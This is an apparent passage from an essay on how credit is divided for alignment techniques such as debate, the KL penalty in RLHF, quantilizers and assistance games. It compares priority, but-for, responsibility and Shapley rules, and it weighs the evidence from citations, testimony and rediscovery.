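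Du and colleagues cite the 2018 proposal by Irving's team as the most similar earlier work and explain that people judge the debates in that proposal. They say they were inspired by Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* and by research on multi-agent systems. They may have taken the word "debate" from Irving's team, but the procedure could easily have come about without the 2018 proposal.

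The method from Du's team is arguably closer to amplification than to debate. They suggest a loop of self-improvement in which copies of a model work together to produce a better answer than one could alone, and the model is then trained to give the agreed answer directly. This is Christiano's loop without the person and the subquestions. Du's team only proposed it, and they don't cite the amplification paper. The shared name "debate" may have drawn attention to the less similar of the two alignment proposals.

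### Two lines of descent

Research on the original kind of debate has continued, much of it with Irving's involvement. A practical flaw in the 2018 argument was that an honest player might need exponentially many steps to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which polynomially many steps are enough, even if the dishonest player uses exponentially many. The rules also cover systems that behave randomly, a case the 2018 paper left open. Irving also co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), on how developers might argue that a system is safe, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which continues the complexity theory.

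Others have taken up the proposal too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, cites both the debate and amplification papers from 2018. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) is about the first worry on the 2018 list, that people may believe whatever they want to hear. Its instructions for generating debates fix each turn's evidence and conclusion in advance and specify the style separately, so the style can change while the facts stay the same.

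All of this work builds on the 2018 proposal. The researchers doing it also know about the other kind of debate, since *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) cited Du's paper within about six months of its release.

Du's procedure has spread separately, into applications unrelated to supervising powerful systems. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), which is about recommending things that users wouldn't expect to like, describes the procedure in detail. It also cites Irving's team for a procedure "to verify the accuracy and safety of powerful AI agents". Du's paper describes the 2018 proposal in exactly those words, so the citation was probably copied along with the sentence. Counting citations would therefore overstate the influence of Irving's team, whose work seems to have contributed almost nothing to this use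 of debate.

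## Rules for dividing credit, applied to the cases

People who agree on everything that happened between the control theorists and OpenAI can still disagree about how much credit Jaques deserves, because they divide credit by different rules. The rules differ most when someone else could have done the same work.

A small example is enough to compare the rules. Two research groups have each published a technique, and a company needs one of them, either one, to build a product. No other company is interested. The finished product is worth 1, and anything less is worth nothing.

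### Priority

Under the priority rule, all the credit for the technique goes to whichever group published first. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists regard a discovery as the property of the first person to make it, which would explain why normally reserved people fight so hard over who was first. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, quote a stricter version by the philosopher Michael Strevens, in which rewards depend only on achievement, not effort or talent, and only the first discovery counts as an achievement.

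Strevens defended the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as a way of spreading researchers across different approaches. Suppose ten teams all pursue an approach with a 60% chance of working, so each has a 6% chance of being first. A team that switches to a neglected approach with a 20% chance of working has an 8% chance of being first (20% × 40%), even if it loses every time both approaches work. The switch also raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 60% to 68%. Rewards for effort or talent would not give teams this reason to switch.

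This defense assumes that later successes add little to the first, which is often false for alignment formalisms. Taylor's 2015 paper had little visible effect on how developers train language models, while later work on similar problems had a large one. *Lack of Recognition Is a Symptom, Not a Cause* (2024), a blog post about credit in physics, illustrates the objection with Erik the Red, who sailed west about five centuries before Columbus but had far less effect on what other people did.

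The rule also gives little credit to people who confirm a result, and Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that it therefore discourages replication. The rule gives equally little credit to people who show that an old idea works at scale, which was the main contribution of the 2017 experiments with human comparisons.

Scientists don't apply the rule reliably. Thomas Schelling is famous for a simple model of how neighborhoods become segregated, but James Sakoda had published a more general one in the previous issue of the same journal. Schelling later wrote a popular book on the subject. Rubin and Schneider think researchers usually credit the person they first hear about. In a preprint of their paper, they add the case of Grete Hermann, who in 1935 found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics. Almost nobody noticed, and John Bell got the credit for finding it again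 in 1964.

### The but-for test

Courts often decide whether an act caused an injury by asking whether the injury would have happened but for the act. The same test can measure credit:

$$\text{credit}(i) = V(\text{everyone}) - V(\text{everyone except } i)$$

Here V is the value of the outcome and i is one contributor. If one group had not existed, the company would have used the other group's technique, so each group gets a credit of 0. Without the company there would have been no product, so the company gets a credit of 1.

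The best argument for this test is that it suits decisions. Someone choosing between two projects should want to know what each choice would change, and the test measures that. But it works badly for dividing credit for a result, because the shares often don't add up to the total. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Each gets 0, so nobody gets credit for calculus. The sum can also be too large. A comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* describes two co-founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each gets full credit, so together they get credit for two companies.

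Christiano raised the summing problem in the argument about ChatGPT, objecting that if Habryka also assigned effects of that size to Google's decisions, OpenAI's existence and everything else that mattered, they would together explain far more than all the variation in AI investment. Another comment defended Habryka's estimate on the statistical grounds that independent effects combine through their squares. A hundred independent factors that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only $100 billion (√100 × 10), although the separate effects add up to $1 trillion. The existence of many other large but-for effects therefore doesn't make a large estimate absurd, but the estimate can't be read as a share of the total.

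### Real causes with a backup

A worse problem is that the but-for test misses some obvious causes. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was also perfect, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and the but-for test therefore doesn't count her throw as a cause. Philosophers call this preemption.

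Hall writes in *2 concepts of causation* that everyone who analyzes causes through counterfactuals accepts counterfactual dependence as enough for causation, but that very few think causation requires it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led David Lewis to propose a radical revision of the best-known counterfactual theory.

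One solution, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, is to test for dependence after changing some of the other facts. If Billy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw. That test alone would make Billy a cause too, so a good model also includes whose rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit it, his throw makes no difference, and only Suzy counts as a cause.

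The same reasoning applies to techniques. If two groups publish the same technique and a company's engineers read and use only one group's paper, only that group helped cause the product, although either could have. OpenAI's team followed Jaques, so Jaques's work was a cause of the KL penalty in language models, even if someone else would have adapted PPO's version a few months later.

The verdict depends on the model. A model that records only that some suitable technique was available can't distinguish the paper the engineers used from the one they ignored. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that there may be no single right model and considers this an advantage, since people can then argue about which model best describes the world.

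### Time gained

A backup is rarely ready at the same moment. If the second group would have needed two more years, then the first group's contribution was two years of earlier use:

$$\text{credit} = \text{value per year} \times \text{years of delay avoided}$$

Christiano recommended this kind of measure in the ChatGPT dispute, suggesting that Habryka estimate how much investment, in dollars, had moved forward in time and by how long. It avoids the all-or-nothing answers of the but-for test, but nobody observes the delay, so the credit depends on the delay assumed. For a technique worth 10 units a year, the credit is 0.8 units if the assumed delay is a month, 10 if it is a year and 50 if it is five years.

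The value per year can be just as uncertain. If demand for a technique doubles annually, the technique might be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive years. Finding it two years late then loses the value of the first two years, which is 3. If the technique's value instead doubles with each year of practice, a two-year delay leaves only two years of use in the same period, worth 1 and 2, and the loss is 12. Christiano's argument that companies had little use for RLHF at first fits the case of growing demand. But engineers also needed years of practice to make RLHF work well, so some of its value depended on practice, and an early start was worth more than Christiano's argument suggests.

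Dividing credit by time gained also has the summing problem. If each co-founder would have needed three years to find another partner, each gets credit for three years. Their credit adds up to six years, even though losing either one would have delayed the company by only three.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, computer scientists who published their definition in 2004, give each cause a degree of responsibility of

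$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where N is the smallest number of changes to the facts that would make the outcome depend on that cause. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote decides the result, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every supporter's vote is already decisive and each has a degree of 1.

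In the company example, the product depends on one group once the other group's technique is unavailable. That takes one change, so if the company drew on both papers, each group has a degree of 1/2. The company has a degree of 1. If the engineers used only the first group's paper, the second group has a degree of 0. The first group has a degree of 1/2, or 1 if the model allows a hypothetical in which the company ignores the second technique even when it is the only one available. Chockler and Halpern note the same ambiguity about Suzy, whose degree rises from 1/2 to 1 if the model allows Billy to throw and miss.

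Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the definition matches how people generally allocate responsibility. It also gives partial credit to a real cause that had a backup, which seems right for many discoveries.

The paper itself raises the best objection to its measure. Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1, but so does each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election, where responsibility seems far more diffuse. The paper concedes that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. It also points out that American law sometimes rejects the discount for a backup and holds a wrongdoer no less responsible when a second wrongdoer also caused the injury. By analogy, Leibniz's independent discovery of calculus might not reduce Newton's credit.

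### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, always divides the exact total. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time in random order, and that each gets whatever value their arrival adds. Their credit is the average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

There are n contributors, S stands for any set of them that leaves out i, and the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

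Three contributors can arrive in six orders. The company completes the product in the four orders where at least one group arrives before it, so it gets 2/3 of the credit. In the other two, the company arrives first and the next group to arrive completes the product. Each group does this once, so each gets 1/6.

| Rule | Each group | The company | Total | Each of two founders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
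| But-for test | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

With n interchangeable groups, the company gets n/(n+1) and each group gets 1/(n(n+1)), so seven groups would share an eighth of the credit. For a similar example with one organization and several job applicants, Sempere guesses that the organization gets (n − 1)/n, but that doesn't fit the post's figures for two and three applicants.

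The Shapley value is the only rule that has all four of these properties: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get the same amount, anyone who never adds anything gets nothing, and credits from separate projects add together. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) prefers it to a measure that sets each player's degree of responsibility by the size of the smallest responsible coalition. In the paper's example, one player can work with either of two others, and that measure gives all three 1/2 even though the first player belongs to both pairs.

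Sempere proposed the Shapley value to effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15, or each fund a separate one worth 10. The joint project fails if either of them withdraws, so the but-for test gives each of them credit for all 15. Both therefore choose it, and the total is 15 instead of 20. The Shapley value would give each of them 7.5 for the joint project, so both choose the separate ones. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperation of this sort.

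Other effective altruists replied that using Shapley values leads to bad decisions once some people have already committed. Suppose Bob has paid for half of the joint project and can't take the money back. Alice can add 15 by paying the other half or 10 by funding something else. Alice should finish the joint project, but its Shapley value to Alice is still 7.5, which is less than 10. Or suppose a charity can save three lives with $5,000 and has a 99.9% chance of getting the money from someone else. A donation there saves 0.003 lives on average, yet a simple Shapley calculation credits the donor with 1.5 lives, more than for saving one person nobody else would have helped. A sensible repair is to treat commitments as fixed and apply the rule only to people who are still deciding. If only one donor is still deciding, this gives the same result as the but-for test.

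The shares also depend on who counts as one contributor. The two groups in the example get half the credit if they are counted together, but a third between them if they are counted separately. With the groups still separate, splitting the company into a research team and a product team, both necessary, reduces the groups' combined share to a sixth, although nobody has done anything differently. Sempere found a similar shift after splitting the Indian government into ten agencies in an example about vaccination.

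Another objection to using the formula for historical credit is that it considers only what each possible set of contributors could have achieved. It therefore gives the same 1/6 to a group whose paper the engineers followed and to one whose paper they never opened. Sempere accepts the even stranger result that, if another organization would have replaced a charity that adds iodine to salt, each gets half the credit even though the other organization did nothing.

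### The cases in numbers

Applying these rules to real cases requires assumptions about who could have replaced whom. The assumptions below are simple but roughly fit the evidence.

The values and delays in this paragraph are illustrative guesses. OpenAI's team could have taken the KL penalty from Jaques's papers or from somebody's adaptation of PPO's penalty, which would have taken another three months. The 2017 team could have based its work on rewards from comparisons on either Akrour's group's work or Wilson's, and without the 2017 team another team would have got there one or two years later. Either Fern's group or Hadfield-Menell's could have supplied the mathematics for AssistanceZero. The KL penalty and comparison-based rewards are each worth 10 units a year, while assistance games are worth 0.1 because few people use them. Without Fern's group, the assistance-game model would have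 appeared nine years later, in 2016, and without Hadfield-Menell's the delay would have been five years.

| Contributor | Claim to priority | But-for | Time gained | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Bound on hidden costs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaques's team | KL penalty toward a frozen trained model | 0 | 2.5 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Akrour's group | Score learned from rankings | 0 | About 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
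| The 2017 team | Comparisons with deep networks | 0 | 10–20 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Fern's group | Hidden-goal model | 0 | 0.9 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Hadfield-Menell's team | Person's policy as part of the solution | 0 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The but-for test is nearly useless here because everyone either had a substitute or had no effect, so it can't distinguish the 2017 team from Taylor. Degree of responsibility separates contributors from non-contributors, but gives every contributor 1/2. Only time gained reflects how much the 2017 team's work mattered compared with the others', but it relies on the least certain numbers in the table.

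Taylor gets no credit for the KL penalty under any rule except priority, and then only if the idea is described vaguely. If it is described as limiting how far an agent moves from a trusted policy, Taylor came before Jaques. If it is described as "a KL penalty toward a reference", the control theorists came before both. Under the other rules, zero is slightly too low, since someone at OpenAI may have had quantilizers in mind. Chockler and Halpern handle such uncertainty by averaging the degree of responsibility over the possible situations. If there is a 5% chance that Taylor's paper contributed, with two other sources available, Taylor's average degree is 5% × 1/3, or a little under 0.02.

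Under the Shapley value, Taylor's credit depends on whether Taylor's paper could have replaced Jaques's. If it could have, there were three interchangeable sources and Taylor gets 1/12, even if nobody at OpenAI had read Taylor's paper. That share is generous, because a quantilizer limits a different quantity and the paper contains no KL penalty.

The 2017 team's share depends heavily on whether a backup team would otherwise have done the work. If so, the 2017 team's but-for credit is 0, and the Shapley value gives each of the four parties a quarter, including the backup team, which never did the experiment. Without a backup, the 2017 team's but-for credit rises to 1 and its Shapley value to 2/3. The priority rule gives the 2017 team full credit for making the basic algorithm work with deep networks, but none for the algorithm itself, which it took from Akrour.

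Christiano's blog posts are hard to place in such a table. The posts might deserve little but-for credit even though Christiano deserves a lot, because he could have proposed the experiment without publishing them. Any rule that treats the posts and the experiment as separate contributors has to divide credit for one person's thinking.

For assistance games, Fern's nine-year lead earns very little time-gained credit, because hardly anyone was using the model in those years. The Shapley value and degree of responsibility divide the credit equally between the two groups, much as Laidlaw's team does in its own account. But this holds only if AssistanceZero needed only the equations. If the project would not have happened without the earlier work at Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell's team becomes necessary, its Shapley value rises to 1/2, and Fern's group gets nothing. For CollabLLM, whose developers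 seem to have used neither model, both groups get 0 under degree of responsibility.

### Rediscovery as evidence that an idea is sound

Merton believed that most discoveries would have had several discoverers if the first hadn't preempted the rest. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes this as the view that discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining. If Merton was right, nearly everyone's but-for credit is close to zero in the long run.

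Independent rediscovery can also be evidence that a formalism is sound, meaning that it describes a real problem well enough to help solve it. Suppose we initially give a formalism a 50% chance of being sound, and each other team working on the problem has a 30% chance of finding it if it is sound and a 10% chance if it isn't. When one team finds it, the probability that it is sound rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. When a second team finds it independently, the probability rises to 90%.

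The original author's credit falls as the number of other teams that would have found the formalism rises. If one other team would have found it after four years on average, the author made it available four years earlier. With two such teams, each with the same constant chance of success every year, the faster one would have taken two years on average, so the author made it available only two years earlier.

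A formalism assumes that the real problem has a certain structure, which no proof can establish. If engineers with a different problem arrive at the same structure, that is some evidence for the assumption, so rediscovery can have value. *Lack of Recognition Is a Symptom, Not a Cause* argues that finding something a second time is redundant and that, for a theorem or a concept, it doesn't even improve the statistical evidence. This is right about theorems, since Taylor's inequality would be no truer if ten people had proved it, but it doesn't hold for the assumption behind a formalism.

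Rediscovery is stronger evidence that an idea is sound when the two teams reached it independently. Two teams that learned from the same textbook may both find an idea because it is the obvious next step, whether or not it is any good. If the chances of rediscovery are 30% for a sound idea and 28% for an unsound one, a rediscovery raises the probability that the idea is sound only from 50% to 52%. Rawlik's overlap with Kappen's group is probably weak evidence for this reason, because both were working with the same equations. The same is probably true of the similar training loops of iterated amplification, expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero, which resemble the much older method of policy iteration. The author's credit still falls in such cases, because a shared textbook makes it likely that someone else would have found the idea soon.

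A loose match is only weak evidence that a formalism is sound, and it doesn't reduce the author's credit, because nobody has rediscovered the formalism itself. For example, almost any method for restraining an optimizer keeps it near some trusted behavior. If 90% of attempted solutions would fit that description when the formalism is sound and 80% when it isn't, a match raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 53%. Rubin and Schneider say in a footnote that what counts as a similar development depends heavily on context, so anyone claiming a match should first say what would not count as one. The KL penalty doesn't match Taylor's bound, so it is poor evidence either for quantilizers or against Taylor's originality.

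Rewind-and-repeat is a better match, but sampling several answers and keeping a good one is so easy to think of that people would do it whether or not it was safe. The chi-squared penalty of Huang's team is also a better match, and it is more informative because the team came partway to Taylor's limit starting from offline reinforcement learning. This suggests that Taylor identified a real danger, though not that the strictest limit is the best one in practice.

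CollabLLM is probably the best evidence of convergence, because it closely matches the hidden-goal model and improved results with real users. But some of the resemblance comes from the shared vocabulary of reinforcement learning, and the match doesn't support what Hadfield-Menell's team added to that model.

The 2017 team borrowed the idea of comparison-based rewards from Akrour's group, so its use by both groups is not independent evidence that the idea is sound. The experiments provide that evidence, and it is stronger than independent rediscovery would have been.

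### Choosing a rule

For acknowledgment in a paper, priority works best if the author describes the idea exactly and also names the sources the work used. Citations don't come out of a fixed total, so nobody needs to calculate shares or leave out a contributor because someone else could have supplied the same idea. A paper that uses a KL penalty should cite Jaques and the control theorists, and one that relies on limiting the probability ratio should cite Taylor. But the shares of a prize fund must add up to the whole, so the Shapley value suits it, provided that the contributors agree beforehand on who counts as one party and exclude people who only might have done the work.

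Funders should use time gained, because their money can only affect the future. This means estimating how long the work would take to appear without them and how much people would use it in the meantime, taking other funders' fixed commitments as given. A formalism that nobody else would write down for ten years is still a poor investment if it would go unused in that time and nobody would build on it later. Funders who are still free to coordinate can act as a single donor and choose the best total, or use Shapley values to avoid the problem Alice and Bob ran into. Past credit matters to funders mainly as evidence of what a researcher may do next.

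None of the credit rules can show whether a formalism is sound. A close match reached from a different starting point is useful evidence of soundness, and a direct test is better. Hermann's objection was as correct in 1935 as when Bell made it again, but it earned almost no credit for time gained because it had no effect for decades.

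## How far citations, testimony and counterfactual claims can be trusted

The judgments about influence in the six cases rest mostly on reference lists, what participants remember, and guesses about what other people would have done. Each kind of evidence has known weaknesses, some of which are worse in alignment research than elsewhere.

### Old papers in a fast-growing field

Machine learning researchers mostly cite recent work. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) analyzed about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 62% of the works these papers cited were from the previous five years, and about 17% were more than ten years old. The median age of cited work rose from 1990 to 2014 and has fallen since. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) found that the share of citations going to work over ten years old had dropped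 12.8% from its 2015 peak in language processing, but only 2.2% from its 2019 peak across other fields.

In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) examined about 300,000 papers from 15 fields and found that the average age of references fell throughout AI, not just in language research, from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. They attribute the fall to how fast these fields produce new results.

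A rough calculation supports them. If researchers picked their references at random from everything ever published in their field, and the field grew by 21% a year, about 61% of references would be less than five years old and about 15% would be more than ten years old. This is close to what Singh's team found.

The explanation hardly matters for tracing influence, because old work goes uncited either way. It's unsurprising that Ziegler's team didn't cite Todorov's paper, which was 12 years old by then, or that CollabLLM didn't cite Fern's, which was 18 years old. But age doesn't explain why neither Jaques's music paper nor Ziegler's paper cited Taylor's paper on quantilizers, which was only two years old when Jaques's appeared and four when Ziegler's did.

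A missing citation is stronger evidence that a team didn't know an earlier paper if teams reliably cite the work they know. Say there is a 20% chance that a team knew the paper. If teams cite such papers 90% of the time when they know them, a missing citation lowers that chance to about 2%. If they cite them only half the time, it lowers the chance to 11%. The lower citation rate looks more realistic for the cases here, because Böhm's team, Chan and Christiano all left out closely related work that they certainly knew.

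Citations that do appear can mislead too. Authors add them to satisfy reviewers or fill out a survey of related work, and sometimes copy them from other papers, as probably happened when a paper on recommendations cited Irving's debate proposal. A citation attached to a particular step is much better evidence of influence. Jaques and colleagues said which of their algorithms they had adapted from Rawlik's, which is hard to explain as a courtesy. The 2017 team's remark that its method could be seen as an instance of an assistance game is the kind of citation that authors can add after finishing the work.

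### Witnesses with something at stake

Participants can fill gaps in the written record, but they have reasons to slant their accounts. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argues that science rewards people for being original but also expects them to be modest, so many scientists want recognition and are ashamed of wanting it. His rule of thumb is that if a biography says its subject had no interest in priority, it will probably describe a fight over priority within a few pages. For example, one biographer called the surgeon William Halsted indifferent to priority, but about 20 pages later included a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated all of a rival's work by five or six years.

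Open disputes over credit have become less common. Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 discoveries that several people had made independently. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92% led to strenuous disputes, compared with 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Merton suggests that scientists had learned to expect rivals. If so, the absence of a quarrel over assistance games is weak evidence that no one felt slighted.

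In alignment research, people may also want to disclaim credit for reasons other than modesty. Engineers may admire a technique that sped up AI, but people who think AI is moving too fast may hold it against its inventors, who can then defend themselves by saying that someone else would have done it. Christiano's estimate that the early work on RLHF brought powerful AI forward by only a few days could serve as a similar defense, while Habryka's much larger estimate for ChatGPT supports a criticism Habryka was already making. Both estimates may be sincere, but neither comes from a neutral observer, and we should be wary of averaging them as if they were independent measurements.

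Testimony deserves more trust when it weakens the speaker's own case, as Christiano's admission that the early start on RLHF was worth less than planned does. It also deserves more trust when it was given before the stakes were clear. Jaques and colleagues named their sources in 2017, when nobody was arguing about who had made ChatGPT possible. By contrast, Christiano's history of the OpenAI project dates from 2023 and reaches back to 2017, long enough for an honest person to misremember who suggested what.

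People can also borrow an idea without knowing it. Merton calls this cryptomnesia and gives an example from the statistician W. Allen Wallis, who co-wrote a textbook that numbered each table by the page it was on. An economist wrote to point out that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis was almost sure that a predecessor had left a copy in the office. He could not rule out having once seen the numbering there and forgotten it, and a historian would have little chance of finding out.

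### Ideas that travel with people

An idea picked up in conversation is even harder to trace than one from a forgotten book. In 2015, the year the quantilizer paper came out, Taylor and Christiano published a paper with Benya Fallenstein on reflective oracles, a mathematical device for modeling agents that reason about one another. So Christiano very probably knew about quantilizers when the OpenAI team adopted its KL penalty four years later, though the two teams' reference lists would not show it.

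Even if someone on the team knew Taylor's argument, that wouldn't make the quantilizer a source of the penalty, since Jaques's papers already contained everything the team needed. At most, the argument might have made that person quicker to accept the penalty or more inclined to see it as a safety measure. Only a dated email, an early draft or a note in the code could confirm that, and none has been found.

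Evidence from two groups can also look more independent than it is when the groups share staff. The same group in Oregon contributed to both reward learning and assistance games. The people who took RLHF from OpenAI to Anthropic and DeepMind would have known which settings failed and how to instruct raters, details that papers often omit. Researchers should check for shared employees, advisers, interns and co-authors before calling two groups independent.

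### Would someone else have done it?

Claims about what would have happened can't be checked directly, but sociologists and economists have studied how often several people make the same discovery. Merton called such discoveries multiples, and in 1961 he defended the hypothesis that all discoveries are potentially multiples. As the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, one piece of evidence was that Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished and others made them again. Another, according to Brooke, was that scientists worry about priority, which suggests they believe rivals are close behind.

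Merton's hypothesis is very hard to refute, because if only one person made a discovery, he could say that the others gave up when they heard about it. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton calling it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis".

In the 1963 paper, Merton added that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has identified well because the record lists the people who succeeded and leaves out those who tried and failed. Suppose each team working on a problem has a 20% chance of solving it within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89% with ten teams but only 36% with two. Few people were working on mathematical models of alignment in 2015, so the two-team case may be the better guide to Taylor's theorem.

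Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied a field where scientists who lose a race to publish still leave a record. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank. The bank keeps the structure secret until publication, usually for two to six months. If two teams upload structures of the same or a very similar protein before either structure becomes public, neither can have copied the other's upload.

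Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded the structure of a pair of linked proteins on March 27, 2013, and a team at Leiden University followed a week later. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden team wrote that the two results were essentially identical.

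In races to publish first, the second paper received 21% fewer citations, a smaller loss than the 59% that structural biologists expected in a survey. Reputation also affected citations. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%. Citation counts are therefore a poor way to compare OpenAI's contribution with that of a small group like Böhm's.

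### From races to delays

In a race like the one between Irvine and Leiden, removing the winner would have delayed the discovery by only a few months. For the other 95% of projects, the delay has to be extrapolated. *How common is independent discovery?*, an article in the newsletter New Things Under the Sun, extrapolates from an earlier draft of Hill and Stein's work, in which 2.9% of proteins had more than one discoverer, and from a 1966 survey of scientists that implied a similar rate. It treats 2–3% as the chance that a rival publishes in any given year. If that chance stays constant, an abandoned discovery will more likely than not remain unmade after 20 years.

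This result depends heavily on how long a period the 2–3% covers. Hill and Stein count a rival only if the two uploads are close together. If structures stay secret for four months on average, the rival must upload within four months before or after, an eight-month window. A 5% chance over eight months is about 7% a year, which gives a much shorter wait.

| Chance of rediscovery each year | Chance that nobody rediscovers it in 20 years | Average wait |
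|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 50 years |
| 3% | 54% | 33 years |
| 7% | 23% | 14 years |
| 10% | 12% | 10 years |

The last row uses the newsletter's illustration of an important idea, since promising problems attract more people. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

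Bikard, who studies innovation at the business school INSEAD, looked for twins across all of biomedicine by finding papers that are repeatedly cited side by side in the same parenthesis. Later authors probably regard such papers as the same discovery. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* describes the 10,927 pairs he found and measures of each pair's similarity, such as how close together the papers appeared and how alike their wording is.

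These pairs are a tiny share of the 29.3 million papers in the database, but that doesn't show that twins are rare. The method can find a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of several papers citing both is available. As Hill and Stein point out, it also misses cases where one team got nearly all the attention. It might well pair expert iteration with AlphaGo Zero, but it could not find a forgotten formalism that somebody later reinvented.

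Wars also provide evidence that separate research communities don't always find the same things, even when both are large and skilled. The newsletter describes research on the First World War, when citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%. Scientists on the two sides drifted toward different topics instead of duplicating each other's work. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, while Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

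None of these rates transfers easily to alignment. Structural biologists know which proteins remain unsolved, mostly use the same method, and can expect one right answer. Someone who proposes an alignment formalism usually has to decide what the problem is first. In 2015, for example, no list of open problems included "the best agent when hidden costs are unknown". The rate for formalisms is therefore probably lower than for proteins.

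Teams that run into the same training failure can look for a remedy in the same textbooks. The claim that someone else would have come up with it is therefore easier to believe about the KL penalty than about Taylor's theorem.

### Discoveries nobody else was near

In 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked readers of LessWrong for examples of discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making. Wentworth thought that researchers who want their work to matter should study these cases. One suggestion was Claude Shannon's information theory, because the nearest earlier work was 20 years old and lacked its central ideas. A commenter nominated logical induction, an alignment formalism that MIRI researchers published in 2016 for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

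Another reply argued that we can be fairly sure a discoverer had no close rivals only if the discovery then went unused for decades, as Gregor Mendel's work on heredity did. But in that case the discovery changed little, and several people rediscovered Mendel's laws before anyone put them to use. If a field accepts a discovery at once, the field was probably ready for it, and rivals may have been close to making it too.

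This is a real but not decisive problem for claims about alignment formalisms. A field can be ready to use a solution that nobody in it was about to find, because good solutions are often much easier to recognize than to produce. Shannon's information theory may be an example. Logical induction so far fits the pessimistic half of the dilemma better, since no standard training technique seems to derive from it.

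The Scientist's *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* reports that neglected work is rarely recognized later. It describes a search through the citation histories of 450,000 papers indexed in 1980 for ones that attracted few citations in their first five years and many in the next 15. Such a search would miss someone like Hermann if the later discoverer collects the citations. Merton saw the risk of neglect as a reason to welcome repetition, because a second discoverer may still get an unnoticed discovery into use.

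A small head start can also matter more than it seems. One of Wentworth's readers imagined a field in which important discoveries have to come in a fixed order, so making one a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year. The argument holds only if the lack of each discovery is what delays the next. The early start on RLHF did not meet this condition, because the lack of larger models, not of RLHF, delayed debate and similar methods.

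### Are they really the same discovery?

All these studies assume that two people found the same thing, and some historians dispute that. The classic source is Thomas Kuhn's 1959 essay on the conservation of energy, a principle that a dozen people are supposed to have discovered, wholly or partly, between about 1830 and 1850. Kuhn found that they had worked on different problems and often said different things. Some studied engines, others studied animal heat, and some followed a German philosophical tradition of seeing all of nature as one. Their work looks like a single discovery mainly because later physicists combined it into one theory.

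The sociologist Augustine Brannigan went further and argued that discovery is a status a community gives to a piece of work. On this account, Mendel was studying plant hybrids and became the founder of genetics only in 1900, when botanists who had reached similar results needed to settle their own claims to priority.

Bikard's method is vulnerable to this objection because it relies on later authors treating two papers as one discovery. INSEAD Knowledge describes credit as a social construct. Hill and Stein's method is much less vulnerable because it matches proteins by their amino acid sequences, regardless of what anyone later says about the papers.

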